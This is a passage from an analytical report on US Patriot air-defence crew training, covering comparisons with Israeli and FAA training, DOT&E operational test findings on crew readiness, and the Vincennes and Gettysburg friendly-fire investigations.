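The 31 months therefore include the time the future officer spent becoming an assistant. An Israeli who stops at that level qualifies after 10 to 18 months and an American after about nine, so the shortest routes to the assistant's seat are nearly the same length.

Israeli and American training differ more in content than in length. All Israeli training for both positions is in air battle operations, so an assistant receives about six months of formal instruction in them. An American assistant received just over two months, because maintenance took up most of the course. Israeli crews must also pass regular practical exams, and anyone who fails one is automatically taken off alert duty.

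The FAA's training for air traffic controllers is closer to an apprenticeship. At the academy, each trainee has roughly two instructors, one to coach and one to check skills. The trainee then works under supervision until a mentor decides they can direct traffic alone. A controller who transfers to another centre repeats this on-the-job stage, although an experienced one may finish it faster.

Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either organisation has found the right length of training. The US Army might reasonably train for less time, for several reasons. An air traffic controller handles real aircraft on every shift and may do so for decades, which justifies a three-year apprenticeship, whereas a soldier may leave after one enlistment. The FAA also tests applicants for aptitude before it accepts them, and Israel picks its officers from sergeants who have already done well in Patriot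 units, so both choose their trainees more selectively than the US Army does.

The comparison also concerns when people may start work, not how much they eventually learn. An American who joins a crew after nine months and stays for three years will have more experience than an Israeli who has just qualified, but will have gained some of it while responsible for live missiles. Above all, the team had no figures on whether people who trained longer made fewer mistakes.

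Brooks and colleagues report that Germany and Denmark also require much more training than the United States. They do not say how long the training lasts in either country, and their own list of countries that operate Patriot does not include Denmark.

### From months to hours

To judge whether nine months is enough, Hawley and colleagues use the psychologist Donald Norman's figure of 5,000 hours as the minimum practice a novice needs to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. They equate this with two years of full-time effort, which would require about 48 hours of practice a week with no holidays.

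The American assistant has at most 1,060 hours of air battle training and experience, about a fifth of the benchmark. Less than half of a 19-week course covers the air battle, which comes to under 380 hours at 40 hours a week. Four months on the job, or about 17 weeks, adds another 680 hours. This assumes that the soldier spends every working hour of those four months learning to fight the air battle, but soldiers also maintain equipment, move the battery and do other duties. By the same calculation, the American officer has at most about 1,400 hours.

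The two comparison groups do not clearly reach the benchmark either. The quickest air traffic controller works about 4,900 hours before certification, and the quickest Israeli officer about 5,400. These totals include every hour at work, even the Israeli soldier's other jobs in the battery. Norman's figure covers only practice, so both organisations probably certify some people well before they have practised for 5,000 hours.

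The quality of the hours also matters. The research Hawley and colleagues cite concerns *deliberate practice*, in which people repeat defined skills under an expert coach who gives immediate feedback. In the units they observed, training was closer to free play, with crews running through a simulated battle without close supervision or much useful criticism afterwards. Counting only deliberate practice, a newly qualified assistant may have had just a few hundred hours, or fewer.

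### How much weight the benchmark can bear

The 5,000-hour figure is less certain than its use in the report suggests. Hawley and colleagues mention that other researchers, including the psychologist Anders Ericsson, put the time from novice to expert at 10,000 hours, and that the number depends on how one defines an expert. Because the figure can double with the definition, it is a poor guide to how long a course should be.

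Later research also weakened the evidence for a link between hours and skill. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled the results of 88 studies. Differences in deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in professions. Among the professionals studied, knowing who had practised more was therefore little help in predicting who was better, though this does not mean that professionals can do without practice. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice, such as practice without a coach.

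In RAND's Patriot tests, Orvis and colleagues grouped soldiers by their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the aptitude test that recruits take. Moving up one category improved performance at least as much as an extra year of experience or frequent training. Soldiers with higher scores lost less of what they were defending, shot down more hostile aircraft and used fewer missiles. Brooks and colleagues add that operators had learned several important skills soon after their initial course, including how to decide whether and when to engage an aircraft.

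These test results are the best evidence against the idea that every operator needs years of preparation, and they cover almost all enlisted operators. But the tests took place before ballistic missile defence became Patriot's main task, and they measured only enlisted assistants, not officers. Experience still mattered in the tests, and the Army would have difficulty recruiting only people with high scores.

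A smaller experiment suggests that the effect of experience depends on the task. In a 1997 study that Brooks and colleagues summarise, researchers ran 28 pairs of control officers and assistants through simulated air battles, varying the number of tracks and how much of the information about them conflicted. Special training in communication did not help. Pairs that had worked together for more hours performed better, but only on tasks that Patriot crews routinely trained for. They did no better than less experienced pairs when information about an unknown aircraft conflicted.

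That result supports the Army board's complaint that crews learned drills instead of judgment, but it also implies that more time in the same kind of unit would not have solved the problem. Hawley and Mares reached a similar conclusion in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007) after watching a unit prepare for a test of new software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

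In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues argue that a course should end when trainees reach a required level of skill, not after a fixed number of hours. Yet they also insist that there is "no way to avoid the 5,000 hour rule". A skill requirement is easier to defend, since it would let a gifted soldier qualify early and keep a slow one in training. It would also be harder to administer, because the Army schedules courses and postings by date.

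The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that 1,060 hours was too few. Better evidence is that the American course gave its assistants only about two months of instruction in air battle operations, while Israel gave trainees for the same position six months.

### Courses and crews a decade later

Training changed somewhat after the shootdowns. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong, adding incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and teaching operators to question the computer's classification of a track. But he reports that courses and unit training did not get much longer.

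The most detailed description of crews from this later period is in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), which reports Army Research Institute research from 2014 to 2016. The researchers interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and 30 in operational units, and watched crews at work.

The enlisted course had grown from 19 weeks to 20. The officers' course lasted about 18 weeks, but the first six and a half covered general leadership and military skills. The other 12 covered air defence as a whole, including short-range systems, so officers spent less than three months on Patriot. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues had put the Patriot part of the course at about four months. If both figures are right, new officers received less instruction on Patriot a decade after the shootdowns than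 soon after them.

The school did this because most new lieutenants went to units that did not use Patriot. But it meant that the people who decide whether to fire had the shortest of the three basic courses. The longest, at 35 weeks, was for warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between sergeants and lieutenants. About six or seven of those weeks dealt with tactics. Applicants needed at least two years of leadership experience in a related job, and the Army preferred those who had also served two years as a control assistant or in a similar post.

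Warrant officers could also serve as tactical control officers, and several told the researchers they had, but Graves and colleagues saw only lieutenants in that role. The assistant would normally be a sergeant or staff sergeant. The researchers instead saw specialists, one rank below sergeant, and in one crew a private of the second-lowest rank routinely did the job. These observations are the clearest published support for Hawley's claim that the Army put junior people at the consoles, although they cover only the crews that the researchers happened to visit.

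They also recorded how long 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina had been in their current assignments. Thirteen were control assistants, four were warrant officers and none was a commissioned officer. Eleven of the 20 had been in their posts for six months or less, but four who had been there for between two and a half and five years raised the average to 14.6 months. Someone new to an assignment may have worked on Patriot elsewhere, so these figures measure turnover better than total experience. They are consistent with Hawley's description of crews that seldom stayed together for long.

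Short postings also affect trainers. Each battery had one who prepared new arrivals and crews for certification as an extra duty. Many trainers received little or no preparation and relied on their own experience or whatever materials the battery already had. One was a specialist who got the role because of turnover in the unit and a "knack for teaching". Some trainers had passed the Army's ten-week course for sergeants who would plan and run Patriot training. The course was demanding, and about 28% of those who took it did not graduate.

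Patriot crews worked through a series of twelve tests, called gunnery tables, and had to pass the eighth before a real mission. Each battery had to keep at least two certified crews, and round-the-clock operations in eight-hour shifts could require a third. Before an overseas deployment, a team from outside the unit ran crews through three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and discussed the results with them. These exercises could last two weeks, in which a crew would spend at most 42 hours in simulated battle.

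Crews probably learned more in those hours than in many hours of ordinary duty, because the evaluators tailored the battles to the region where the unit was going and added surprises. But staff at a facility that offered advanced training told Hawley's team that crews often needed extensive remedial work there, on skills their own units should have taught them, before they could use the advanced training.

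Hawley and colleagues suggest that the Army model air defence careers on those of its own pilots. Many Army pilots are warrant officers who keep flying throughout their careers, while commissioned officers who learn to fly eventually become commanders and staff officers. A similar path in air defence would let people stay at the consoles without giving up promotion. The Army would also have to fill the officer's seat with specialists instead of using it as an early posting for lieutenants.

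### The Ukrainian course

In early 2023, the Army trained about 65 Ukrainian soldiers to operate and maintain Patriot at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, where its air defence school is now based. The course took about ten weeks, half the length of the American enlisted course, and the soldiers then trained further in Europe. By May, Ukrainian crews were using Patriot against Russian missiles.

The Ukrainians could complete the course in ten weeks because they arrived with air defence and combat experience. They already knew how to read a radar picture, work with other units and make decisions under attack, so the course could concentrate on how Patriot differed from the systems they had used. An American recruit has to learn air defence and Patriot at the same time, so the Ukrainians' short course does not show that nine months of training is enough for a recruit.

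Ukraine also needed crews urgently because any delay left its cities less protected, so its commanders had good reason to accept less preparation than they would have wanted in peacetime. The length of the Ukrainian course therefore indicates how quickly experienced people could be trained in an emergency, rather than how much training the job ideally requires.

It does suggest that experience with other air defence systems can replace much of the time a beginner needs. The closest American equivalent to those students would be a sergeant or warrant officer moving to Patriot from another missile system. A lieutenant straight from university, like those Graves and colleagues saw in the control station, has no such experience.

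## What operational tests showed when events departed from the script

Operational tests are better evidence of how well crews perform than the length of their training course. In these tests, soldiers from a regular unit, rather than the manufacturer's staff or professional testers, use a system under realistic conditions before the Army fields it. When the Army tested a new air defence command system in 2022, for example, the operators came from a battalion at Fort Bliss, according to *Tests Begin on Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense System* (2022). A test directorate collected data on both the equipment and the soldiers.

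The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests, approves the Army's test plans, and publishes its own assessments every year. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head described the job as ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluations. Much of the case against Patriot training rests on Hawley's work, so an assessment from outside the Army is valuable.

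An operational test measures the crew along with the machine. If soldiers who barely know the new software lose a simulated battle, evaluators cannot tell whether the software or the soldiers were at fault. Hawley and a colleague reviewed a sample of operational tests in 1990 and concluded that poorly prepared crews were among the most common reasons tests failed to resolve the questions they were designed to address. A unit that receives new equipment with too little training can catch up through use, but a test crew often cannot, because the test is run only once.

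### The PDB-6 test

Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) was a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq in 2003. The Army used the same test to try out the larger command post it hoped would give Patriot units a better picture of the air battle. Hawley's team followed the test unit from autumn 2005, when it began learning the new software, and then evaluated the soldiers' part in the test.

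Hawley says the unit failed to meet its performance objectives because of how it trained. The programme focused on completing training events rather than on what soldiers could do afterwards. It neglected air battle operations, which were the core of the test, and gave crews too little useful feedback after each exercise. His team had described the same faults in its 2006 report on Patriot training.

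The test ran from August 2006 until early 2007. DOT&E covered it in two successive yearly chapters titled *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, named after Patriot and MEADS, the system then meant to replace it. Soldiers fought simulated battles on real Patriot equipment at Fort Bliss, took part in exercises with other air defence units and kept a unit running in the field. In three flight tests, Patriot intercepted two ballistic missiles and a cruise missile.

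The crews performed worse than the missiles. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were "all-too-frequent" during the test. These conditions included dropped tracks, tracks the system had matched wrongly, and lost network connections. He gives no count, so we can't tell whether crews had improved since the war.

The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. In its 2007 chapter, DOT&E reached nearly the same conclusion but limited it to "some Patriot operations", and added that the software had increased some operators' workload.

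Hawley's objection to badly prepared tests also applies to this conclusion. To show that the standard was too low, the evaluators needed crews who had met it and still failed. These crews had missed their training objectives, so their errors could have come from incomplete training, a low standard or faults in the software. Hawley warned that the poor preparation undermined any verdict on the new software and command post, but he agreed with the finding about training and did not apply the warning to it. The conclusion still has some support, because the unit had gone through the training that the Army provides with new equipment, and other units that received PDB-6 the same way would probably have been no readier.

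The test may also have been easier than the Army had planned. Government auditors use the term "hollow test" for one that meets the testing requirement but adds little knowledge. When crews are not ready, planners may restrict or script events so that the test can continue, and Hawley saw a great deal of this during the PDB-6 test. If the planners removed situations that crews could not handle, the crews would probably have made more errors in the original version than he observed.

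### What the release request left out

After the test, the Army sought a conditional release, which allows units to receive a system while some problems remain to be fixed. According to Hawley, the Army gave the usual assurances in its request that all was well, and mostly ignored the crews' errors and inadequate training. Both had shown up clearly in the results and resembled the failings the Army board had found behind the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release on the promise of later fixes.

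This account comes from someone who lost the argument, but he also describes rules that would produce such an outcome without anyone intending it. When a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager must submit a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. No similar rule covered training. The evaluator decided that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands that run the Army's courses and units, so it could only tell them about the problem.

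Army testers also classed soldiers' performance as support for the system, not as part of the system's performance. They tended to assess it mainly with questionnaires. Hawley thinks questionnaires are useful but insufficient, because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

DOT&E had more freedom to press the point but was slow to do so. In its 2007 chapter, it recommended more realistic cyberattacks and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, but made no recommendation about training. In the 2008 chapter, it advised the Army to try out its tactics, procedures and training before the next operational test.

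### Four upgrades, one criticism

Before the operational test of the next upgrade, PDB-6.5, the Army held a trial of crew procedures at Fort Bliss in May 2009. DOT&E's chapter for that year lists 102 critical tasks for Patriot soldiers. The Army confirmed 19 of them as written, made minor changes to another 19 and rewrote 46. It could not test the remaining 18 because shortages of time and money had reduced the trial to a single phase in which the unit never moved. The operational test began six months later, so crews had to learn many new procedures in a short time.

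In a 2011 Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley quoted J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, on the most recent Patriot test. Gilmore said the system's growing complexity required operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". The article does not identify the test, but the date suggests it was the test of PDB-6.5. The 2007 finding was the same but applied only to some operations. This time, DOT&E also formally recommended that the Army improve Patriot training.

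DOT&E made a similar criticism after each of the next two upgrades.

| Software | Operational test | DOT&E's finding on crews | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to February 2007 | Some operations required more expertise than the training standard provided | DOT&E, 2007 |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training | DOT&E, 2010 |
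| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements | DOT&E, 2013 |
| PDB-8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | Training was still inadequate for complex engagements | DOT&E, 2017 |

The findings have different causes. After the PDB-6.5 test, DOT&E concluded that the shortened trial had kept the Army from thoroughly examining its procedures, and that the resulting engagement procedures had reduced performance against some threats. Even a well-trained crew that followed those procedures would have performed worse against those threats than it could have.

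The main complication in the PDB-7 test was that the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E called the transfers understandable but noted that they left the test unit with many inexperienced users and large differences in skill. It asked the Army to limit such transfers in future so that test units would be representative.

The test unit was full of newcomers, but it may have resembled many units at their home bases, since turnover was also high among the Patriot soldiers whom Graves and colleagues studied a few years later. It was a poorer guide to crews in a war zone, because those crews had received the experienced people.

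The PDB-8 trial was a full initial operational test, whereas the earlier ones were more limited user tests. Patriot intercepted all five of its live targets, but DOT&E still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. A flight test on a range shows whether the system can hit a target that everyone agrees is hostile, while the 2003 crews made their mistakes in judging whether a target was hostile.

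In 2018, DOT&E assessed PDB-8 as at least as effective as PDB-7, and the results supported the Army's decision to field it. The assessment also reported new problems in how the system fitted its operators, and its only recommendation was to fix them. It did not repeat the advice to improve training, which DOT&E had given since 2010, but it still listed training among the "long-standing shortfalls". The details are in a secret report. DOT&E's 2019 entry on Patriot dealt with cybersecurity, and the pandemic then delayed developmental testing of the next upgrade, PDB-8.1, from June 2020 to a projected date in March 2021.

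The evidence comes from four operational tests over eleven years, fewer than the number of annual reports suggests. DOT&E's 2015 and 2016 reports both repeated the PDB-7 finding without a new operational test. Even so, the four tests covered different software and all led to the same criticism, which is hard to dismiss as the result of one unit's bad preparation.

### The Integrated Battle Command System

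The Army's newer command system connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other sensors through a single network, instead of tying each battery to its own radar. This could reduce the isolation that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but it also gives crews more equipment to understand.

Its first user test took place from March to May 2016. DOT&E reported that the assessment of operators covered only basic air defence missions, partly because the software was immature and unstable and partly because they lacked training on the new equipment. The test therefore could not show how crews would handle difficult engagements, a loss of knowledge that Hawley had warned about ten years earlier.

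A second user test, from July to September 2020, showed preliminary signs of better reliability and stability, according to DOT&E. The Army completed the initial operational test in October 2022. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, a chapter of its 2023 report, refers to a secret evaluation prepared for the full-rate production decision. Improved reliability removes one of the obstacles found in 2016, but it does not show that the crews were better trained.

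In November 2023, the command system took part in a larger test campaign that DOT&E describes as almost entirely simulated. The Army designed the campaign to evaluate a new radar, used a limited set of scenarios, and set no test objectives for the command system. DOT&E had expected a follow-on operational test to begin in the summer of 2024, but in its 2024 chapter it scheduled the test for the 2025 campaign.

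### How closely the tests resembled 2003

Operational tests let crews make mistakes in unexpected situations without killing anyone. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events went "off-script" and operators faced situations they had neither seen nor trained for. He argues that rote training makes crews brittle in the same way as the computer's engagement logic. If so, the crew and the computer may fail in the same unusual situations, which defeats the purpose of human supervision. Hawley does not compare the number of errors in scripted and unscripted events, so the size of the effect is unknown.

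The tests also left out much of what had made the 2003 engagements difficult. For PDB-6, the Army had only one simulator of the kind it needed, so it could test just one battery at a time, although the loss of the F/A-18 had involved two batteries and a battalion that reinforced one another's mistake. For the PDB-6.5 test, a second simulator let the Army present a battalion with an air picture from two batteries. Identification had been the central failure in the Tornado's case. In its 2006 chapter, DOT&E asked the Army to upgrade the simulators to model electronic identification of friendly aircraft, and it repeated the request in 2012.

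When the Army had a Patriot battery track a realistic anti-radiation missile target, the type of threat Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for, the operators made procedural errors, which the Army later corrected. It planned to check the corrections in a flight test in December 2007, but both targets failed shortly after launch. In 2016, the Army postponed another such test to 2021 because it had no target available. Tests with few aircraft in the sky also don't show whether a crew can avoid friendly fire when there are many, and from 2005 to 2017 DOT&E kept recommending that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

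Tests are a poor measure of vigilance too. Soldiers at a missile range know a target is coming, so they cannot reproduce the long, uneventful watch that worried General Vane. During the PDB-7 flight test, they also overheard the range's communications as the launches took place. DOT&E could not tell what effect this had. It recommended unannounced launches within long time windows, and the recommendation was still open in 2017.

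The tests' limitations can also make crews look worse than they are. Test crews have only just learned the software, and some of their errors would probably disappear after a few months of use. The simulated battles may contain more difficult engagements than a crew would meet in a typical deployment.

Because these biases run in both directions and DOT&E does not publish counts of crew errors, the tests cannot be used to estimate the rate of friendly fire or how much additional training would reduce it. DOT&E's public reports also do not define a "complex" engagement or state how many crews failed at one. The reports do show that, over eleven years, the Pentagon's own evaluators repeatedly found Patriot crews unprepared for the harder part of their job.

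Some tests tire their crews. The 2016 test of the command system included three 72-hour missions, long enough to disrupt sleep. But no test can make soldiers afraid. A test crew that waits ten more seconds before firing to check a track risks only a bad test result, while the crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming straight at them.

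## What later and earlier combat shows

In combat, crews do fear for their lives. In the two best-documented cases outside Patriot, the crews of the US Navy cruisers USS Vincennes, in 1988, and USS Gettysburg, in 2024, each fired at an aircraft that was no threat. Both ships carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, much as Patriot does on land. Investigators later compared what each crew believed with what the equipment had recorded, and examined how the crew had trained.

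### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The plane, an Airbus, was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles, killing everyone. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

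Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could check the crew's testimony against the ship's magnetic tapes, which recorded, second by second, what the radar measured and which buttons many of the operators pressed. The tapes contradicted the crew's testimony on most of the points that had made the aircraft look hostile.

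| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, code 6760, throughout the flight | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude 15 nautical miles from the ship | About 11,000 feet and climbing | 7,700 feet, in one operator's recollection |
| Altitude when the missiles launched | More than 12,000 feet and climbing | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, and descending |
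| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Leaving the airway and turning to attack |

Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped with it. Fogarty traced the false code to the way one console worked. The identification supervisor, a petty officer, selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway. His device read identification signals from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved, and he left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. A military aircraft on the ground could have replied, and its code would have appeared on the device as the airliner's. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that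 label to the track on the ship's large screens.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The crew's recorded radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 40 miles, 7,000 feet at 30 miles and 10,000 feet at 20 miles, all close to the true figures. The inquiry concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until about 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. Then the tactical information coordinator, another petty officer, began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing.

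Rogers was watching the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude. He relied on an experienced officer beside him to follow the air picture. That officer passed on the report without checking it against the altitude readout on his own console. He later testified, "I reacted to people," meaning colleagues he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

### Stress and expectation

Because the tapes and the testimony differed so much, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The medical experts thought the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment": once he was sure the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he unconsciously rejected information that contradicted this and misperceived the rest as consistent with it.

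The crew was under real stress. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room. The coordinator was reportedly shouting by the end. He thought the officer in charge of the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he took on a leading role, and others accepted his reports.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The F-14s had flown one patrol a day, starting at about 0700 GMT on each of the previous two days. The airliner took off at 0647, 27 minutes late. A sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the delay, a difference in time zones and the darkness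 of the room. But Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled that Sunday, so the crew should still have considered an airliner a strong possibility. One officer stood up and said the track might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the track remained labelled as an F-14.

The evidence for scenario fulfilment is weaker than its fame suggests. The medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's stress. The inquiry's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one that carried the altitude reports, so what the coordinator said is known mainly from testimony. Some of that testimony got the timing wrong. One operator remembered seeing 7,800 feet just before the missile hit, but the aircraft passed through that altitude about half a minute later, as it fell.

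Simpler mistakes could also explain the reports. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out the shrinking range, which others heard as altitude, or might have confused the two numbers on his display. Judging by the tapes, the crew may also have read data from the wrong aircraft. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number used by another ship, the USS Sides. Soon afterwards, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 that the identification supervisor later remembered. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but did not discuss confusion over the old number in its opinions. A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3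 1988* also considered organisation and context as well as stress.

### Would correct reports have saved the airliner?

The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have been decisive. In his view, Rogers had no prudent alternative, because an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at his ship during a gunfight and not answering warnings.

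Crowe's argument has some force, because standing instructions labelled every aircraft leaving Iran as an assumed enemy, whether or not anyone had called it an F-14. But Rogers had permission to engage at 20 miles and waited because the aircraft was not emitting the signals he expected from an attacker. He might also have waited if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing.

All three officers defended his decision, given the information he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer was faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. A differently redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that the Secretary of Defense ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

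### A ship with the highest training rating

By the Navy's measures, the Vincennes was very well prepared. It held the highest readiness ratings for personnel and training, and the inquiry judged its training adequate for the mission. In May 1988, on the way to the Gulf, the crew had practised against 17 attacking aircraft, fired two missiles successfully and begun a series of three exercises on the rules of engagement. These ratings and exercises did not predict the crew's poor performance in combat.

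The inquiry described gaps in the crew's preparation that those ratings did not reflect. The Navy sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so she left one fleet exercise early and skipped two others that normally prepared ships for the region. In the exercise against 17 aircraft, recognising an airliner from its behaviour was not the air defence team's main task. Normal air traffic was flying nearby, but the crew told friend from enemy mainly by encrypted Mode 4 replies, which airliners cannot give. The briefing on arrival covered commercial traffic only in general terms, and the regional command first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

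Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the position beside him, where the officer also had to report to headquarters by radio. The inexperienced officer who took over as the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist thought the change weakened the team under stress and removed a check on the petty officers' reports.

The tapes show the new coordinator repeatedly pressing the wrong button to engage the target while another operator asked more than twenty times for permission to assign a guidance radar to it. The coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. These mistakes did not cause the misidentification, but a readiness rating is supposed to rule out this kind of difficulty with a basic procedure.

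Fogarty recommended that the Navy train crews for conflicts where airliners are present, for instance by flying some target drones along commercial routes with civilian codes. He asked for a study of stress aboard modern warships, and the Navy later funded research on decisions under stress. Crowe also wanted better displays, including one that would show the captain whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

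On the Vincennes in 1988, the computer had the right altitude and transponder code, but the crew believed one another's mistaken reports. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer showed missiles that were not there, and the crews believed it. Training operators to distrust automation would have been the wrong remedy for the Vincennes. A crew trained to check any report that would justify firing, whether it came from a computer or a colleague, would have had a better chance in both cases.

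The contrast is imperfect because the equipment on the Vincennes made the errors easier to make. The device that picked up the stray code did not follow the target automatically, and a captain who wanted the altitude had to look away from the main screen.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships there with missiles and drones. Within about a minute, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it, and both survived. The second missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy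 F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake.

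Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives much of the detail behind the summary of the 152-page investigation. The two ships had been apart for nearly 60% of their time under way. Their joint training included a group sail of only two days, and an official in the group said they had worked through a list of tasks with no chance to try another approach when one failed. This resembles Hawley's complaint that Patriot units completed training events without learning from them.

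The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and aircraft, went down regularly and was out for about three hours that evening. The IFF system also had repeated faults, and the group had done little about them. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. A crew that trusts a faulty IFF system will treat a friendly aircraft's failure to reply as evidence that it is hostile. This was also part of what happened to the Tornado.

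Confusion over plans made this worse. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved that night's air defence plan, and some units never received it. When the Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. Later, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown", so anything still approaching would have looked like an attack.

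The investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised the battle watch captain, who took almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement to order a stop to the firing. A faster order would probably have come too late for the first aircraft, but it could have protected others, since the cruiser had targeted a third jet without firing at it.

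The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's proficiency and the state of its equipment. The Gettysburg had entered the area only on 18 December, so the group had little time to correct either problem while fighting.

Of the combat cases, this one has the clearest official finding that training contributed to a shootdown. The finding concerns how ships and aircraft worked together, and the Navy did not report in its summary that individual operators lacked skill. Longer courses for those operators might therefore have changed little. The investigators also cannot separate the effect of training from that of the broken equipment, because a well-practised group might have noticed the faults sooner, and working equipment might have made up for the poor practice.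 The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the public version, so outsiders cannot see how the investigators weighed training against equipment.

### Patriot in Ukraine and the Gulf

Patriot has seen much more combat since 2022 than in the 2003 war, but there is little public information about its crews. Ukraine's crews are the best-known example of success after a short training course. In May 2023, the Pentagon's press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, confirmed that they had used Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. They did so within weeks of the system's arrival, but they already had experience in air defence, so their success is little evidence of how beginners would perform.

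In August 2024, Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, a case listed in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026). Even if a Patriot did, no one could draw lessons about training from the case until investigators established whether the crew, the aircraft's IFF or the coordination between units had failed.

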